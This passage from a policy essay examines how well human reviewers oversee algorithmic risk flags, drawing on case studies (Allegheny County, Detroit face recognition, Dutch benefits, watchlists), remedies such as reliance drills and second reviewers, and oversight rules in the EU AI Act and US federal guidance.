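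Accountability can reduce automation bias, and judges are publicly responsible for their decisions. But the effect of accountability depends on which mistakes people get blamed for. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score might protect a judge who wants to be lenient, which may be why sentences for sex offenders fell overall after Virginia introduced a score that could only authorize longer ones. A high score could expose a lenient judge to blame, because dismissing it leaves a record that someone may find later.

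Whether reviewers can see evidence besides the score probably matters most. In Allegheny County, Colorado and the admissions office, people had important information that the software lacked. Without it, reviewers can do little more than guess whether the score is wrong. But visible evidence doesn't help if nobody reads it, as happened with Sergio Ramirez's credit report.

### When the advice is written by a language model

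Most of these studies presented risk as a number. A language model can instead write a paragraph about why someone looks dangerous, or summarize a long file so that the reviewer doesn't have to read it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which a chatbot's writing suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the opinions they held. A reviewer who lets a chatbot draft the reasons for a decision might likewise come to believe them.

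In studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite, users also took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Even skilled programmers supervising AI agents tended to assume that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

These experiments did not involve risk flags, so it is uncertain how large any effect on police officers or bank staff would be. But summaries could discourage reviewers from checking the underlying records, which helped in Allegheny County. Suppose the county's software had summarized each family's history from the faulty data. A screener would have read, in clear and confident prose, that the family had no previous reports, and might never have opened the records that showed otherwise. The summary would have seemed to support the low score independently, even though both came from the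 same mistake.

### Tests of possible remedies

One proposal would have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the score, to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted this habit. But Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, found that members of the public predicting re-arrests did not anchor on a tool's predictions.

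In a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting a score for bail and loan decisions, including explaining the score and asking people to make their own prediction before seeing it. Some of the changes improved predictions, but with every format participants couldn't judge how accurate the score was, didn't rely on it more when it was better, and showed racial bias in how they used it.

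Having reviewers decide before they see the score may still be worthwhile because it creates a record. If a reviewer's first judgment is "no concern" and the final one is "refer to the police", the agency knows that the score made the difference. Without the first judgment, it can't tell whether the reviewer deferred to the score or already agreed with it. The Colorado teams also heard the allegation before the score, though they took no formal first vote. The trial did not test the order, so it can't show how much that helped.

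Explaining a system's output to its users has had mixed results. In research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, explanations of Facebook's news feed helped users understand how it worked but not judge whether its output was correct. Other studies found that explanations can mislead people, and that very complicated ones make a system seem less accurate. The Allegheny tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing its inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check the original records. Reasons are probably most useful when they direct a reviewer to a document that could disprove them.

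Showing uncertainty may help reviewers, especially with rare harms, but displaying a probability is evidently not enough to make people use it. The Colorado software showed the estimated chance of foster care in the corner of the screen, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for the maximum score of 20, but the workers seem to have discussed only the score. Agencies could also show reviewers how much a score depends on the choice of model. An officer in the admissions study who saw both of an applicant's scores, say a 4 and an 8, would have had good reason not to rely on either. Lee and colleagues showed each officer only one score, so their trial did not test this.

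The last proposal is to mix in test cases whose correct answers are known. Bengio and colleagues suggest "reliance drills", which check whether employees depend too much on an AI system, but they give no measured effect. The Allegheny fault worked as an unplanned drill. Screeners handled low scores and false alarms differently, which an ordinary count of overrides would not have shown.

A drill needs true flags as well as false ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on false flags alone. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. The review then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which is excellent. In the earlier example of planned violence, the odds that a flag was true were about 1 to 111. If the test cases resemble real ones, this reviewer's approval would raise those odds to about 1 to 12, so roughly 12 of every 13 people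 whose flags were approved would still be harmless.

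## Designing human review and limits on the use of flags

When a harm is rare, most of the flags that even a good reviewer approves are on harmless people, so the rules about what may follow an approval matter as much as the reviewer's skill. The table compares eight of the earlier cases. A "miss" means failing to act on someone dangerous.

| Case | Legal bar on acting on the flag alone | Quality of review | Outside recipients | Cost to the decider of a miss / a false alarm | Redress |
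|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist match at a gun sale | Yes | FBI staff confirm identity and search for a legal ground | Dealer, who sees only "delayed" | Public blame / very little | Reason for a denial, and correction |
| EU air passenger match | Yes | Staff must find grounds for suspicion | Police and customs | Blame / very little | Weak, as few passengers learn of it |
| US terrorist watchlist | No for the No Fly List, varies elsewhere | Several officials read one side of the story | Thousands of agencies | An inquiry / almost nothing | Fullest for US citizens and residents refused boarding |
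| Sanctions alert in a credit report | No, only a contract | Left to the car dealer | Lenders and dealers | A large fine / one lost sale | Written dispute |
| Dutch benefit score | No bar on delaying payment | By hand, without the reason for selection | Few | Political pressure / very little | Objection, compensation years later |
| Detroit face match, 2019 | No specific rule, only a printed warning | Detective sought confirmation | Prosecutor and magistrate | Unsolved case / little until the lawsuit | Lawsuit |
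| School gun alert | No, only a school procedure | Correct within two minutes | 15 people, then patrol officers | Possible deaths / little until the lawsuit | Lawsuit |
| Chatbot referral | No, only company policy | Trained staff who see one account | Police and FBI | Lawsuits / complaints | Appeal against a ban |

The flag stayed advisory in gun checks and, as far as the published figures show, usually in air passenger screening. In both, the law bars decisions based on a match alone, and staff must find something more. The best evidence that the legal bar itself matters comes from New Jersey, where state law makes the same watchlist entry enough to stop a gun sale.

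Legal limits on the use of flags and good human review each need the other. E-Verify's strict rule does not protect workers who fail to contest a mismatch. In Baltimore County, the reviewers were right, but no rule stopped armed officers from coming. Telling outsiders very little probably helps too. A gun dealer who reads "delayed" has no accusation to act on, unlike Sergio Ramirez's car dealer.

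In all eight cases, a miss has worse consequences for the decider than a false alarm, so the consequences of errors hardly distinguish the cases. FBI staff face the same pressure as the other deciders, but they can't refuse a gun sale without a legal ground. Redress mostly came after someone had already treated the flag as a decision. Eight cases can't prove much, especially since several became public only because something went wrong.

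### A review procedure

Suppose the screening system from the earlier example, which looks for 100 people planning violence among 10 million, flags a farmer who bought two tons of fertilizer and posted an angry message about the government.

The reviewer first sees the purchase record and the post, with a note that these triggered the flag. The note is important because Dutch benefit staff did not know why the software had picked a claim, so they could not resolve the doubtful point and close the file. The reviewer sees the score only after writing down a provisional view. Experiments have had mixed results on whether this order improves judgment, but it adds little work and makes it possible to tell when a score changed a reviewer's mind.

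The reviewer then writes a reason that cites something in the file, such as "he grows 400 acres of wheat, and this is a normal amount," rather than just "high score." Reviewers can slip into stock phrases, and a language model can write a convincing reason for either decision, so an auditor should regularly check a sample of the reasons against the records.

If the reviewer is still worried, the case can go to investigators, but nobody may freeze the farmer's account or arrest him without new evidence. That evidence should probably have looked different if the flag were wrong, a test that the Detroit lineup failed. A supplier's report that he also tried to buy detonators would pass this test, but a second database showing the same fertilizer purchase would not. In an emergency, an agency may have to act before it has such evidence, and the restriction should then end within days unless a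 judge sees evidence for it.

Any adverse action also needs a second reviewer, who reads the evidence without knowing what the first one concluded. The second reviewer should have the time and access to look for new evidence, such as the farmer's planting records, because someone who only rereads the same two documents will usually repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

The first reviewer must be able to close the case alone, and closing it must take no more work than passing it on. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to leave a "mandatory" case uninvestigated, which made it easier to agree with the software. The closure should stay on the farmer's record so that the same purchase does not trigger another flag next month. A new fact could still reopen the case.

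A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the flag. The simplest method is to send recipients a link to a live record instead of a copy, so that anyone who opens it sees the current status. The link doesn't help when someone describes the flag over the phone, so callers should have to give a reference number that dispatchers can check.

Reviewers also get tired and lose skills. Mitchell and colleagues, writing about people who supervise AI agents, recommend rotating staff, training them to recognize fatigue and finding ways to preserve their expertise. An agency that reviews risk flags could help preserve that expertise by having its staff judge some cases without a score.

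### What the review would achieve

Suppose a reviewer forwards 80% of the example's 90 true flags and 2% of its roughly 10,000 false ones. That leaves 72 true flags and about 200 false ones, so about 26% of the remaining flags are correct, compared with 0.9% before review.

At ten minutes a flag, human review takes about 1,680 hours, roughly one person's working year. An agency that screens 10 million people for possible killers could hardly argue that it can't afford one reviewer's salary.

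The next table adds a second reviewer for the 272 flags that remain.

| Stage | True flags left | False flags left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| One reviewer | 72 | 200 | 26% |
| Second reviewer who always agrees | 72 | 200 | 26% |
| Second reviewer with new evidence and the same accuracy | about 58 | 4 | 94% |

The last row optimistically assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but it still shows how much more an independent check can add than a second signature. Reviewing each of the 272 cases for a full hour would add only 272 hours.

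Requiring a second approval means more plotters are missed. The software misses 10, the first reviewer drops another 18, and the second drops about 14 more. It therefore makes sense to require the second approval only for adverse actions. Investigators could still look into all 272 people, as long as they didn't harm the 200 or so who had done nothing.

Assuming that the reviewer passes only 2% of false flags is also demanding. Allegheny County's screeners investigated more than half of the families mislabeled "mandatory", while Omnilert's monitoring dismissed nearly all of the objects flagged as possible guns. A low rate is realistic when a reviewer can find the answer by looking closely at a picture, but much less so when the reviewer has to guess what a person will do. If this reviewer passed 10% of the false flags, 1,000 harmless people would remain flagged alongside the 72 plotters.

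A lower threshold would overwhelm a single reviewer. In the earlier variation, there would be about 50,000 flags, and reviewing them at the same pace would take five people. If the agency kept only one, each flag would get two minutes, and the reviewer would probably no longer catch 98% of the false ones. An agency should therefore have to show that it has hired enough reviewers before it lowers its threshold.

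### Limits on the spread of flags

These steps protect the farmer only from decisions by the agency that follows them. If the agency sends his name to a bank, the bank may have no review process.

The strongest protection is a law that lists the permitted uses of a flag and forbids all others. Federal gun law takes this approach by listing the grounds for refusing a sale. An agency can still interpret an item on the list too broadly, as critics say the Department of Veterans Affairs did when it reported people who needed help managing their money to the gun background check system.

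Agencies could also send the evidence with each flag, including its date, source and any known doubts, instead of a bare score. The recipient could then spot a wrong birth date. But evidence reveals more about a person than a score does, and an intelligence agency will often refuse to share it. The recipient also may not read it, as happened with Ramirez's credit report.

Expiry removes a flag after a fixed period unless someone renews it with new evidence. Germany automatically deletes air passenger records after six months, so automatic deletion is technically feasible at large scale. However, copies held elsewhere can survive, and officials may renew flags out of habit. Expiry can also erase a correct warning. The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened eight months after OpenAI banned the shooter's account, so a six-month limit would have removed the flag before the attack.

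Access logs record who opened or copied a flag. The Dutch fraud list had no such record. Logs are useful only if someone reads them, and they can't show what an employee told a colleague over the phone. The EU's AI Act will require organizations using high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. That minimum may be too short. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams about ten months after the face search that returned his name, so logs kept for only six months could have been deleted before his arrest.

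Publishing override and error rates would show how often reviewers disagree with the software and how often the flags they approve are wrong. An override rate is easy to manipulate because a manager can tell staff to reject a few more flags. Error rates are harder to fake but also harder to measure, since agencies rarely learn what happened to people whose flags they dismissed. Both rates are more informative alongside results from test cases with known answers.

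The last control is to require fresh legal authority for each new use, which forces an agency to defend the change in public. Legislators may grant that authority too easily after an attack, or in very broad terms.

Internal risk assessment is a weaker substitute. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) advises departments to keep looking for new risks as a system's use changes, and to consider whether people can contest its output. But it is only guidance, and a department could assess a new use and go ahead on its own judgment. The toolkit also scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Unless the department adds its own weights, a catastrophic risk with the lowest likelihood therefore scores 5, the same as a minor risk that is almost certain.

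*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a US federal body that studies how agencies work, warns that risk regulation handles structural harms better than harms to individuals. This makes it a poor way to deal with a mistake that ruins a few people. The report recommends publishing risk assessments and being willing to retire systems that don't deliver results.

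### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many that governments and companies use in policing, migration, hiring and access to essential services. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system.

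Article 26 also requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time for oversight, although "support" could be read to include it.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can lead to detention.

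When police run face recognition on recorded footage, Article 26 forbids them from making a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on the result. Police might get around this ban just by adding a lineup based on the match. They also need authorization within 48 hours of a search, unless the search is for an initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. That exception would probably cover the kind of search that led police to Williams.

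None of these duties applies yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed above were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products will follow on August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. The Act will not automatically cover every high-risk system already in use when the rules start, which gives organizations a reason to install one early.

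The same package weakened a more general training duty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organizations no longer have to ensure that staff have sufficient "AI literacy" and need only support its development. But the Act's core obligations stayed in place.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also notes that a duty of awareness is hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a supplier warned about automation bias, but not whether an officer remembered the warning at the end of a shift. Inspectors would learn more by giving officers test cases with known answers.

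### US rules for high-impact AI

Under a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), US federal agencies treat AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Biometric identification and risk scores in law enforcement are presumed to be high-impact.

An agency using high-impact AI must test it first, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train its operators and offer appeals where appropriate. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the tool or get a waiver. The requirements don't apply to intelligence agencies, including the National Counterterrorism Center, which handles many watchlist nominations.

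Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results among the 28 agencies FedScoop contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses and pulled back four others. The Department of Energy relabeled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Justice Department and DHS, which do much of the screening described in earlier sections, had posted no update. DHS was partly shut down at the time, and a missing update does not prove it skipped the tests. But its high-impact tools include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database.

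Agencies also differ widely in which AI uses they call high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, which counts about 3,600 federal uses. Even careful agencies lack some guidance, because GAO found that OMB had not clearly explained how to audit systems that process sensitive information (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*).

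Whether an AI tool counts as high-impact depends largely on whether its output is the "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* reports that the official must also look at the underlying record and not rely solely on the AI's summary.

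This is a sensible description of good review. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM argues that such a review gives the decision its own justification, so human oversight alone is not enough for the exemption. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that a tool can strongly affect who gets hired and still be exempt from the safeguards.

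The exemption is also circular. It applies only if officials review the record independently, but an exempt agency no longer has to do the testing and monitoring that might reveal whether they do. An agency could fix this by testing a sample of its reviewers before claiming the exemption.

### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

OPM's memo fits a warning made five years earlier in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and argued that most evidence shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore give false reassurance and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools, because officials can answer objections by promising human review without fixing the software.

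The EU ruling on air passengers and California's rules on automated decisions both support this. In each, human review helps make the tool legally acceptable, and no regulator has to measure how well it works first.

In Allegheny County and Colorado, however, workers had information that the software lacked, plus the time and authority to use it. Given the results there, the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Green has a stronger case against rules that require human review without requiring any of those conditions.

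Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that Article 14 is meant to work alongside other safeguards. It mentions risks that persist after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements, so human oversight is not supposed to excuse a bad tool. That reply is good in principle, and regulators will be able to test it in practice once the rules apply.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than banning algorithms or removing the reviewers. An agency would first have to write a report justifying the tool and giving evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine the report, and the agency could not use the tool without democratic approval.

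A published justification might have revealed years earlier that the Dutch benefit model used nationality. But parliament had pushed for a harsh fraud policy, so it might well have approved the model anyway. Voters may be no stricter, judging by the Finnish survey on air travel. A requirement to provide evidence would therefore probably protect people better than a vote, and it could also apply to companies such as TransUnion, which need no public approval for their products.

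### Who takes the blame

Reviewers may also be blamed for the failures of a system they barely control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology's reputation instead of a person.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators relied on another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored recurring problems with a clogged filter, and the control room's design had misled the staff.

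The principal in Baltimore County was in a similar position. Her mistaken call brought the police, but the people who designed the alerts had greatly increased the chance of that mistake.

The comparison fits other cases less well. The Detroit detective had a clear warning and could have checked Williams's alibi, so blaming him is reasonable. In Tumbler Ridge, the lawsuits target OpenAI, whose managers overruled some of the staff who had read the messages. Often no reviewer is penalized, and the flagged person suffers most of the harm. Dutch parents lost their benefits, while the fines for unlawful data use were imposed on the finance minister.

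Reviewers should still bear some responsibility, since people check software more carefully when they have to answer for the result. They should answer for what they control, such as whether they read the file and gave an honest reason. Managers should answer for the threshold, the time allowed per case and the design of the alert.

In the example, the reviewer wrongly closes 18 true flags in a year. If one of the people flagged later kills someone, punishing the reviewer for a careful decision would teach colleagues to escalate doubtful cases. An agency could protect staff who followed the procedure and recorded a reasonable ground for closing the case. That protection would have to end if an audit showed that the reviewer had not opened the file.
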